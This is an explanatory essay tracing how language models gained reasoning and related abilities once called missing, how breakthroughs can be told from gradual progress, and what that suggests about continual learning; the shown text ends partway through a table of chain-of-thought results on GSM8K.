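# How Reasoning, Long Context, Tool Use and Multimodality Arrived in AI, and What That Suggests about Continual Learning

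## Which abilities was AI said to be missing?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved quickly since 2020, and throughout that time people have listed abilities the models lacked. Critics did this to argue that the whole approach would stall, and builders to decide what to work on next. The lists included step-by-step reasoning, reading very long documents, using other software, and handling images and sound, all of which models can now do to some degree. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning after release as an employee does on the job, is now at the top of many lists. A missing ingredient is an ability that people say AI systems lack and need before they can do most human intellectual work.

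### How a language model learns, and when it stops

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It generates text by picking one, adding it to the sequence and repeating the process. A neural network computes the probabilities. It consists of a very large number of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects another.

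The weights start out random. In training, the developers feed the network enormous amounts of text and at each position compute a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is close to zero when *p* is close to one, and it grows without limit as *p* falls toward zero. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the penalty, moves every weight a tiny step that way, and repeats this on the next batch of text. Whatever the finished model has learned about chemistry or French is stored in its weights.

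A second stage, called reinforcement learning, usually follows. The model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score can reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as a test that runs the model's code.

*Teaching AI to learn*, a 2026 explainer from the AI news site Transformer, points out that a model's weights normally stay fixed once a company releases it, so a user who praises a good answer changes none of them. The model can still use its input, up to a limit called the context window, which is measured in tokens. For Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, the limit was about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. A model can learn a task from examples in its input. A model shown four English words with their French translations, and then a fifth English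 word, will supply the French. Researchers call this in-context learning, and OpenAI first demonstrated it convincingly with GPT-3 in 2020. It changes no weights, so the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends.

Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) define continual learning as incremental learning from a non-stationary stream of data, one whose character changes over time. For a language model in use, that means making lasting improvements from experience without losing earlier abilities. Keeping those abilities is the hard part. A training step reduces the penalty only on the current batch, but it changes the same weights that hold everything the network learned before. A network trained on something new therefore tends to lose what it learned earlier, quickly and drastically, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than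 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may be more prone to it. The brain seems to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in largely separate groups of neurons, while the neocortex adjusts slowly.

### Marcus's four prerequisites

In February 2020, a few months before GPT-3, the most capable language models wrote fluent paragraphs that often made no sense. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning (learning with many-layered neural networks), took this as a sign that the field was heading in the wrong direction. He wanted what he called robust AI, meaning systems that apply what they know reliably and carry it from one setting to another as an ordinary adult would, even if they aren't superhuman.

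He named four prerequisites. The first was a hybrid architecture that combines neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit handling of variables and rules that ordinary software uses. The second was a large store of knowledge, much of it abstract and causal (for example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape). The third was reasoning over that knowledge. The fourth was what psychologists call cognitive models, which are running records of who and what is in a situation and how it changes.

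Marcus's evidence came from testing existing systems. When a prompt told OpenAI's GPT-2 that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaners and not yet picked them up, and asked where the clothes were, the model answered "at my mom's house." Given six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, it put the total at seventeen. Both answers were of the right type, a place and a number, but wrong. Google's chatbot Meena named the same heavy metal band as its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines, and Marcus concluded that it kept no lasting record of its own preferences even during a short conversation. Memory was therefore already among the abilities AI was said to be missing. Marcus also listed catastrophic forgetting, which he called catastrophic interference, as a weakness that neural networks had had for three decades despite many proposed solutions.

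Marcus did not think scale alone would supply the missing abilities, and compared the hope that reasoning would emerge from ever larger training sets to "waiting for a miracle." He cited Meena, which Google had trained on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2 and which still contradicted itself. He also had an older, more general argument, based on a simple neural network trained to copy binary numbers but shown only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, a person answers 1111, but the network answers 1110. Adding layers did not help. Marcus held that networks of this sort interpolate well among their training examples but generalise poorly beyond them, and that the open-ended world keeps producing cases beyond them. He granted that scale had succeeded at Go and speech recognition, but said these were closed domains. He allowed that adding images to the training data might help, but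 doubted that it would fix the lack of internal models, since blind children build rich ones without sight.

The copying experiment gave a clear result, but it tested a much simpler kind of network than GPT-2's transformer, and how far the result applied to transformers was open to dispute even then. The observations about GPT-2 and Meena show that the abilities were absent in early 2020, but they don't by themselves show that only a new architecture could provide them. Marcus himself gave the best reason for caution, in a footnote answering the objection that hybrid systems had never worked well. He replied that people had given up on deep learning in the early 2000s, and that it later succeeded more because of better hardware and larger data sets than because of any fundamental change in the algorithms.

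### What 25 experts named

Marcus was one person with a programme to defend. Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed a wider group, and her interviews are the best record of what informed people thought was missing just before the large models arrived. *Canaries in Technology Mines*, a 2020 workshop paper by Cremer and Whittlestone, draws on interviews with 25 experts, most of them from machine learning and computer science and the rest from psychology, animal cognition, philosophy, mathematics, neuroscience and engineering. Cremer asked them what deep learning will never be able to do and which limitations others fail to notice. The target was a system that performs as well as an average adult on the cognitive skills needed for economically relevant work.

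Experts gave Cremer and Whittlestone more than thirty limitations of AI. These included mathematical reasoning, defined as the ability to develop, identify and search proofs and to follow a logical deduction, and flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and retrieve it for use in new settings. Reading comprehension meant following narrative and themes through a long text, and visual question answering meant answering open-ended questions about a picture. Continual learning, the ability to learn continuously as new data arrives, was listed separately from at least two similar abilities, learning from a constantly changing stream of data and reinterpreting old data in the light of new information without retraining from scratch. Cremer and Whittlestone kept each expert's own wording and warned that several names might turn out to cover one problem. One name, such as "reasoning" or "continual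 learning", may also cover several abilities that arrive years apart, and an observer who waits for all of them will see nothing at first and then a sudden arrival.

The experts disagreed about scaling. The optimists had seen performance improve as researchers added data and computing power. They found it plausible that the field already had the basic insights and that skills such as reasoning and planning would emerge with further scaling. The pessimists thought essential ideas were missing and that scaling would prove infeasible or wasteful. Cremer chose her interviewees for the variety of their arguments, so the interviews cannot show which view was more common.

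Cremer and Whittlestone also argued that some abilities underpin many others, so success on one underlying ability could lead to a run of further advances, possibly an abrupt one. They said forecasters should watch for such a success as an early warning. They mapped the dependencies between abilities themselves, without a panel of experts, and called the result preliminary.

### The builders' version

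By 2023 the people drawing up lists of missing abilities were often admirers of the models. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research spent months with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. They were impressed, but near the end of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023) they listed what it still lacked. It had no long-term memory and a context window of only about 8,000 tokens. It also planned badly, which they linked to its writing one token at a time without being able to go back. The list includes continual learning by name, because the model doesn't change after training and has no mechanism for learning from user feedback or keeping up with changes in the world. Further training on new data risks damaging what it already does well.

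Bubeck and colleagues asked whether a bigger model and more data would fix these faults or whether the design had to change, and they did not claim to know. But the remedies they suggested all went beyond size: letting the model call outside tools such as a calculator or a search engine, adding a slower deliberative process to supervise the quick next-word prediction, and building long-term memory into the architecture.

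In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that models had great raw ability but that obvious handicaps kept much of it out of reach. He called the removal of these handicaps "unhobbling". Developers had already removed some of them by training models on human feedback, getting them to write out intermediate reasoning steps before answering (a chain of thought), and giving them tools and longer context windows. In his view, models still lacked long-term memory, full use of a computer, the capacity to think for a long time about a hard problem, and the background knowledge of a company that a new employee picks up in the first weeks. He counted unhobbling as a separate source of progress from greater computing power and more efficient algorithms, and he expected it to continue at a brisk pace.

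Aschenbrenner's list of missing abilities was nearly the same as Marcus's, but he interpreted it differently. Marcus took the lack of reasoning and memory as evidence that the foundations were wrong and could not be fixed gradually. Aschenbrenner thought the machine basically worked, and saw much the same gaps as handicaps to be removed one after another. The two views lead to very different expectations about how a missing ability will arrive.

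### Continual learning moves to the head of the list

Dwarkesh Patel set off the current debate in June 2025 with a complaint in an essay for his interview show, the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). By his estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools around language models to help produce the show by tidying transcripts, finding clips to post and drafting essays passage by passage. These are short tasks whose inputs and outputs are both language, and he scored the models at five out of ten on them. It bothered him more that the score never rose. A human editor who starts at five improves by noticing what the audience likes and studying the failures, whereas the user of a model can only rewrite its instructions.

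He compared this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once and makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker cold. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. Patel conceded that models do learn within a session. After he had rewritten a few paragraphs of a joint essay, the model began making good suggestions for the next one, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Having the model summarize its session in writing seemed brittle to him outside programming, where most of what matters is already text. He saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current kinds of models, and he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does.

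People disagree about how much this ability matters. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that cannot build up context cannot serve as employees. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that learning on the job matters but replied that other weaknesses limited models first on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, models at the time were poor at completing long tasks. He also thought machine and human learning differed only in degree, with models learning less from each experience and judging their own work less reliably, but improving at both. Patel's evidence is one user's experience with one kind of work, so it is stronger evidence that the gap exists than of how many jobs depend on closing it.

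In his essay, Patel expected "a huge discontinuity" in the value of AI once someone solves continual learning, since copies of one model could pool what they learn across thousands of jobs. But he did not expect a company to announce one day that it had solved the problem. Because companies release innovations early, he expected to see a broken first version well before anything that learns like a human, which would give plenty of warning. The two expectations are compatible because a technique can improve in small steps and still become valuable all at once, when it is reliable enough for employers to use. In December 2025, Patel argued at more length that continual learning would arrive gradually.

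Others looked at the same history and expected a sudden advance. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by the blogger Zvi, collects replies to Patel, including one from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin wrote that the limitation felt like the sort that holds until someone discovers "a magic trick". His example was reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the method behind the reasoning models that OpenAI and others began to release in 2024. Zvi guessed that the answer was one weird trick away, or perhaps ten working together. Researchers are also divided again over whether scaling is enough. Transformer quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert, who expects continued scaling to yield something indistinguishable from human learning, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who expects a major change in the algorithms and thinks the field is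 three to five big papers away.

All of these forecasts assume something about how AI gained the abilities it was missing earlier. Buterin's assumes that a single trick produced reasoning, and Patel's assumes that new abilities first appear in broken versions. Model release dates and published test scores can show which of them is right about the history, first for reasoning and then for long context, tool use and multimodality (the handling of images and sound).

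## How can a breakthrough be told from gradual progress?

Buterin and Patel could both be right about reasoning, because Buterin was talking about how someone finds a method and Patel about how well the first products work. The arrival of an ability has at least four parts: the idea of how to do it, measured performance on a test, the resources needed to reach a given score, and use, which begins when people can get the ability in a product and rely on it. Each part can be abrupt or gradual regardless of the others.

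Older technologies show that the size of a jump on one measure can be a poor guide to its practical importance. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology to learn whether AI might make one. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power, although the evidence on cost is weak. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. AlexNet, the neural network often credited with starting the deep learning boom in 2012, mattered more for its idea than for its score. Its error rate in an image recognition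 contest was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as progress far above what people would have expected from the past trend, and measures it in years. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A jump of at least 10 years counts as substantial, and one of at least 100 years as large. A jump is robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to fall well outside it.

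The size of the jump depends on the curve the researcher extends. If ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially, the *Great Eastern* came some 400 years early. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that British warships were growing along something closer to a hyperbola, which rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Against that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

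Of the 38 trends in Grace's summary (she gives 37 in her opening), 53 per cent had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 32 per cent had at least one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and the first intercontinental missile. These jumps occurred only about once per thousand years of trend, but they accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

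These percentages are too high for technology in general, because the researchers were deliberately looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019) gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, so 32 per cent is something like an upper bound. Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures closer to the product's overall purpose. The two AI trends in the collection, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump of ten years, but these are only two cases.

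A discontinuity in this sense is a level shift, a one-off rise above the trend. A slope change is a lasting change in how fast the measure improves. Suppose a test score has been rising by 10 points a year. A method that adds 15 points at once, after which the score resumes rising by 10 a year, produces a level shift equal to a year and a half of progress. A method that adds nothing at first but raises the pace to 20 points a year produces a slope change, and within two years it will have added more than the first method. Level shifts and slope changes often occur together. After a new family of superconductors appeared in 1986 and 1987, the record superconducting temperature jumped, and its average rate of increase went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a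 quick observation that needed checking.

### Three measures for language models

To detect either kind of change in AI, researchers need a measure that stays useful for years. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't, because models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method. Some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, and their scores show how much harder the second is. Researchers can then compare a model tested only on the easy benchmark with one tested only on the hard one. The method estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. It doesn't use dates, yet the estimated capabilities rise roughly in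 a straight line over time, so a level shift or slope change should stand out. A jump in one ability may still not be visible in the average.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. For OpenAI's o3, this was about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

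A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily be trusted with two hours of work. Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent one. If a model were equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, it would be about a third as long (log 0.8 / log 0.5). Horizons are also measured on a particular set of tasks, mostly in software. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 tasks and finds that human time predicts difficulty for AI fairly well overall, but with a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. An apparent change in the pace of AI progress could therefore come from the tasks used to measure it.

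The compute-equivalent gain measures the improvement from a single technique as the factor by which training compute (computing work spent on training) would have to increase for the old method to match the new one. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated this gain from published results for techniques that developers add after the main training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser. Most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, though the added training typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as the original training.

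These multiples can be converted into years using the growth rate of training compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate of about 4.1-fold a year for notable models. At that pace, a fivefold gain equals about fourteen months of scaling and a twentyfold gain about two years. Both fall far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but two years is a long lead in AI. A technique can change what models do without being a discontinuity of the kind AI Impacts counted.

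### Steady trends and rare inventions

A smooth trend can also hide the inventions that produced it. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used results from more than 200 models to estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better training methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. But the paper's formula assumes that efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year, so it would spread a sudden gain over the years around it. Variants of the formula in which the gains depended on scale fitted the data almost as well.

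In a November 2025 study, Gundlach and colleagues tested individual inventions. They replaced newer components with older ones in small models, trained the models, and measured how much more compute the older versions needed. Most single changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested together reduced it by less than a factor of ten, far short of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' estimate implies for the whole period.

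They found that most of the missing gain came from inventions that help more at larger scale. Before 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a running memory forward. The transformer, which replaced them, can relate each token directly to all the earlier ones. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer at a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much at a better level.

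The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. Suppose the avoidable part of the prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) for the old design and *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, where *C* is training compute and *b* is larger than *a*. If we set the errors equal, we find that the compute-equivalent gain grows in proportion to *C*^(1−*a*/*b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found for the changes made to transformers after 2017.

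Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the training budget that the trend among notable models implies for 2023, which is well below the largest budgets of the time. At that budget, they estimate that the switch to transformers brought a 352-fold improvement. A 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together the two changes make up 88 per cent of the improvement the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that progress has been "more punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture.

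The experiments used models of at most 29 million weights, so the large factors are extrapolations over a huge range. The two changes keep their majority share when the researchers vary the difference between the exponents by a quarter, but a 6.5-fold gap with the earlier estimate remains. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. Still, it shows how an idea can appear on a definite date but bring its gains gradually over years, as budgets grow. Tests on small models alone may therefore show little benefit.

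### How a test can create a jump

Gradual improvement on single steps can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task with probability 0.90^50, or about 0.5 per cent. At 95 per cent per step it succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, and at 99 per cent about 60 per cent of the time. On a five-step task, the same improvement from 90 to 99 per cent per step raises success from 59 to 95 per cent, which looks much less sudden. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model never notices and repairs one.

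The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped for a similar reason. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew about as fast as the fastest liners averaged in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years, but the record was unaffected until 1919, when one had the range to cross and did so at about four times the speed of the best liner.

Researchers have argued since 2022 over how many of the jumps in language models are of this kind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. The paper lists dozens of cases. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion weights scored 1 per cent, one with 13 billion scored 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion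 scored 80 per cent, according to figures quoted in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025).

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes most of this to the scoring. As models grow, the training penalty for each token, −log *p*, falls smoothly, so *p*, the probability of the right token, rises smoothly. If a test gives credit only when all *n* tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly *p*^*n*, the same formula as in the 50-step example. If the test counts wrong tokens, the expected number is about *n*(1 − *p*), which falls steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic this way, the jumps became smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance when every token had to be right.

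They also examined the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. More than 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other scores a multiple-choice question as one if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and zero otherwise, so a small shift in probability can change the score from zero to one.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide small gains that compound, and they found that models gave correct answers increasingly high probability even while scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because it did not account for why the intermediate steps improved when they did.

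Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic, because a model that gives 2724 for 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the curves look smooth because they are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from 10 to nearly 100 per cent seem modest.

Some thresholds remain when the scoring method changes. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and compared their test scores with the average training penalty. On exam questions and mathematical word problems, models of every size stayed at chance until the penalty fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, they also measured the probability given to the right answer, which can rise by any amount, and found the same threshold. Scores climbed gradually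 after the threshold, so this was a slope change rather than a level shift. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a stricter case, an artificial retrieval task that a transformer needs a minimum number of layers to solve at a given difficulty.

Other replies support the view that progress is gradual. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) compared 19 models on a set of problems. Models scored near zero below a certain level of training compute and much better above it. A line fitted to the weaker models' scores predicted the stronger models' accuracy on every step except the last, which in one group of problems was simple division. The last step was probably the exception because errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

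Berti and colleagues also describe a 2026 study in which Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small models of each size from different random starting weights. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. One run can therefore show a real jump even though the odds of success change gradually.

So some thresholds are real, but a jump in a pass-or-fail score is weak evidence of one. The jump still matters, because an employer who needs all 50 steps done gets almost nothing from a model with 0.90 accuracy per step and a good deal from one with 0.99. Tracking accuracy per step makes it possible to see the change coming.

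Most of these curves also plot scores against size or training, not date. An ability that appears between two model sizes will seem sudden to the public if no company releases a model in between. A long run of failure also does not prove that the design is at fault. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its makers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

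### Four facts to establish

Four facts about each missing ingredient can show which parts of its arrival were abrupt and which were gradual. One is the first demonstration, the earliest published result in which a language model showed the ability on a test, even if it did poorly or needed a lot of help. This dates the idea. Another is the first general product, the earliest one that members of the public could use for tasks of their own choosing, which excludes laboratory prototypes and systems built for a single task. If years separate the two, the idea alone was not enough to make the ability usable.

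Another marker is the date a model reached a named human baseline. "Human level" could refer to paid volunteers answering quickly, specialists in the subject or professionals given a day, and models may pass these groups years apart. The date is therefore meaningful only alongside the test, the people who took it and the conditions.

The last fact is what the model still fails at. A model can match people on short questions but be unreliable over a long job. Even at 99 per cent accuracy per step, it would fail about two in five 50-step tasks.

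## How far had reasoning come before the first reasoning models?

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, researchers had spent seven years getting neural networks to write out their working. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written solution. They trained an LSTM to produce the solution before choosing an option. The model wrote ordinary words and issued instructions, such as "divide", to a program that did the arithmetic.

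The network chose the right option 36.4 per cent of the time, while standard networks did no better than the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. Most of the problems it solved needed only one or two operations. The written solutions were essential because there are far too many possible long calculations to search through, but each line of a solution is usually only about one operation away from the line before.

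### Checking many attempts

Four years later, OpenAI tried the same idea with GPT-3. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 arithmetic problems that a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve in two to eight steps. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 models, or trained them further, on the written solutions. A model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6 per cent of the test problems when it wrote out the steps, and 5.2 per cent when it was trained to give only the answer.

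A mistake partway through a solution usually made the rest wrong, so Cobbe and colleagues added a second model, a verifier. They had the first model generate 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained the verifier to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. With a verifier, the 6-billion-weight model slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model about 30 times its size. But the score fell beyond about 400 solutions per problem, probably because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

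Cobbe and colleagues also extended the trend for fine-tuning without a verifier, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 weights, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80 per cent of the problems. They offered the figure as a reason to look for better methods, which soon made a model that large unnecessary.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it does roughly the same amount of sequential work before writing "the" as before writing the answer to a hard sum. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues argued in *Show Your Work* (2021) that this partly explains why models that wrote good code could not predict what the code would do. A network with *L* layers has only *L* rounds of processing to reach an immediate answer. If it first writes *k* tokens of working, each token becomes input for the next pass, so the chain of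 operations leading to the answer can be up to about (*k* + 1)*L* rounds long.

Nye and colleagues had their model write its working in a space they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 and 7 make 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2, 5 and the carried 1 make 8, and then the answer, 86. The text also serves as memory. Writing a result down may stop small errors from building up, because a slightly uncertain internal value for 6 becomes exactly "6" in the text.

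"Show Your Work" tested whether models did better with a scratchpad, where they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. It trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. Models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one did better as they got larger. With only four examples in the prompt, the scratchpad raised a 137-billion-parameter model's score at evaluating polynomials from 8.8 to 20.1 per cent. At predicting the output of Python programs, the best scratchpad model got 26.6 per cent of tasks right, against 10.3 per cent for the best model that answered directly. But the scratchpad model needed much more training data, and with only a few hundred programs to learn from, the scratchpad made performance worse.

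Nothing in a scratchpad checks that each step follows from the one before. A scratchpad also contains only one approach to the problem, as the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers later developed techniques meant to fix both weaknesses.

### Steps from a prompt alone

In the summer of 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had found a simpler method. They had a character in the game explain the working, and the model solved sums it otherwise got wrong. The players posted screenshots rather than test scores, and the trick had little immediate effect on research.

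Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, also led the study that made the method famous, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers didn't change the model's weights. They put eight problems with worked solutions in the prompt, followed by a new one. In one such problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

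On GSM8K, this raised the score of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model, from 17.9 to 56.9 per cent. Wei and colleagues then tested why it worked, using LaMDA, a smaller Google model that scored 6.5 per cent without reasoning steps and 14.3 per cent with them. When LaMDA wrote a row of dots before the answer instead, it scored 6.4 per cent, so extra tokens alone did not help. This fits the account above, since a dot carries no intermediate result forward. When it wrote the reasoning after the answer, it scored 6.1 per cent, which suggests the model used the steps to reach its answer.

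The worked examples were mostly unnecessary. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed them and started the model's reply with "Let's think step by step." A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions went from 10.4 to 40.7 per cent on GSM8K, not far below the 48.7 per cent it reached with eight worked examples. A five-word sentence cannot teach arithmetic, so most of the ability must already have been in the model's weights. But the phrase did not help on the two tests of common sense, and it made little difference on easy sums.

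Majority voting gave another large gain. A model usually picks the most probable token at each point, but if it instead picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it writes a different solution each time. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) had models write 40 solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer.

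Suppose the model attempts the apple problem 40 times. Eighteen solutions end at 9. Ten leave out the lunch and end at 29, seven stop after the first step at 3, and five end at various other numbers. Most of the solutions are wrong, but 9 still wins the vote because wrong solutions tend to end at different numbers. Voting fails when a model misreads a problem the same way most of the time. It raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 per cent without a verifier or further training, but the model had to write 40 times as much.

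### Training on better reasoning

Other researchers tried to train the improvement into the model's weights. In *STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2022), a model attempts many problems step by step, and the developers keep the solutions that reach the right answer. For problems the model gets wrong, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. They then fine-tune the model on both sets of solutions and repeat the process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes this training as close to reinforcement learning, because it rewards whatever reasoning succeeds.

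STaR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and GPT-2 could not begin to improve this way even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because a model can guess the right answer and then train on the bad reasoning that came with it. In 2021, Nye and colleagues had proposed a more direct version, in which reinforcement learning would reward a model for correct answers, with a smaller reward for longer working, and the model would discover how to use the scratchpad. The basic idea behind reasoning models was therefore published almost three years before o1.

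Google instead built Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reported that Minerva correctly answered nearly a third of more than 200 undergraduate problems in physics, chemistry, economics and other subjects. The paper also tested it on MATH, a 2021 collection of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model in the paper that introduced MATH had scored 6.9 per cent. Minerva scored 33.6 per cent, and 50.3 per cent with majority voting.

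In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI returned to verifiers in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A verifier trained only on final answers learns to approve solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They therefore paid people to label about 800,000 individual steps as good, bad or neutral, and trained a model to score each step. They used this scorer to choose among many solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. On a sample of MATH problems, it chose a correct solution 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 for a scorer trained on final answers and 69.6 for majority voting.

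### How much came from larger models?

The table shows what each technique added while the underlying model stayed the same, except that Minerva is PaLM with more training. Scores are percentages of problems solved.

| Test | Model | Change | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3, 6 billion weights, fine-tuned | Steps before the answer | 5.2 | 20.6 | Cobbe and colleagues |
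| GSM8K | GPT-3, 175 billion, fine-tuned | Verifier | 33 | 55 | Kojima and colleagues, citing earlier work |
| GSM8K | PaLM, 8 billion | Worked examples with steps | 4.9 | 4.1 | Wei and colleagues |
| GSM8K | PaLM, 62 billion | Worked examples with steps | 9.6 | 29.9 | Wei and colleagues |
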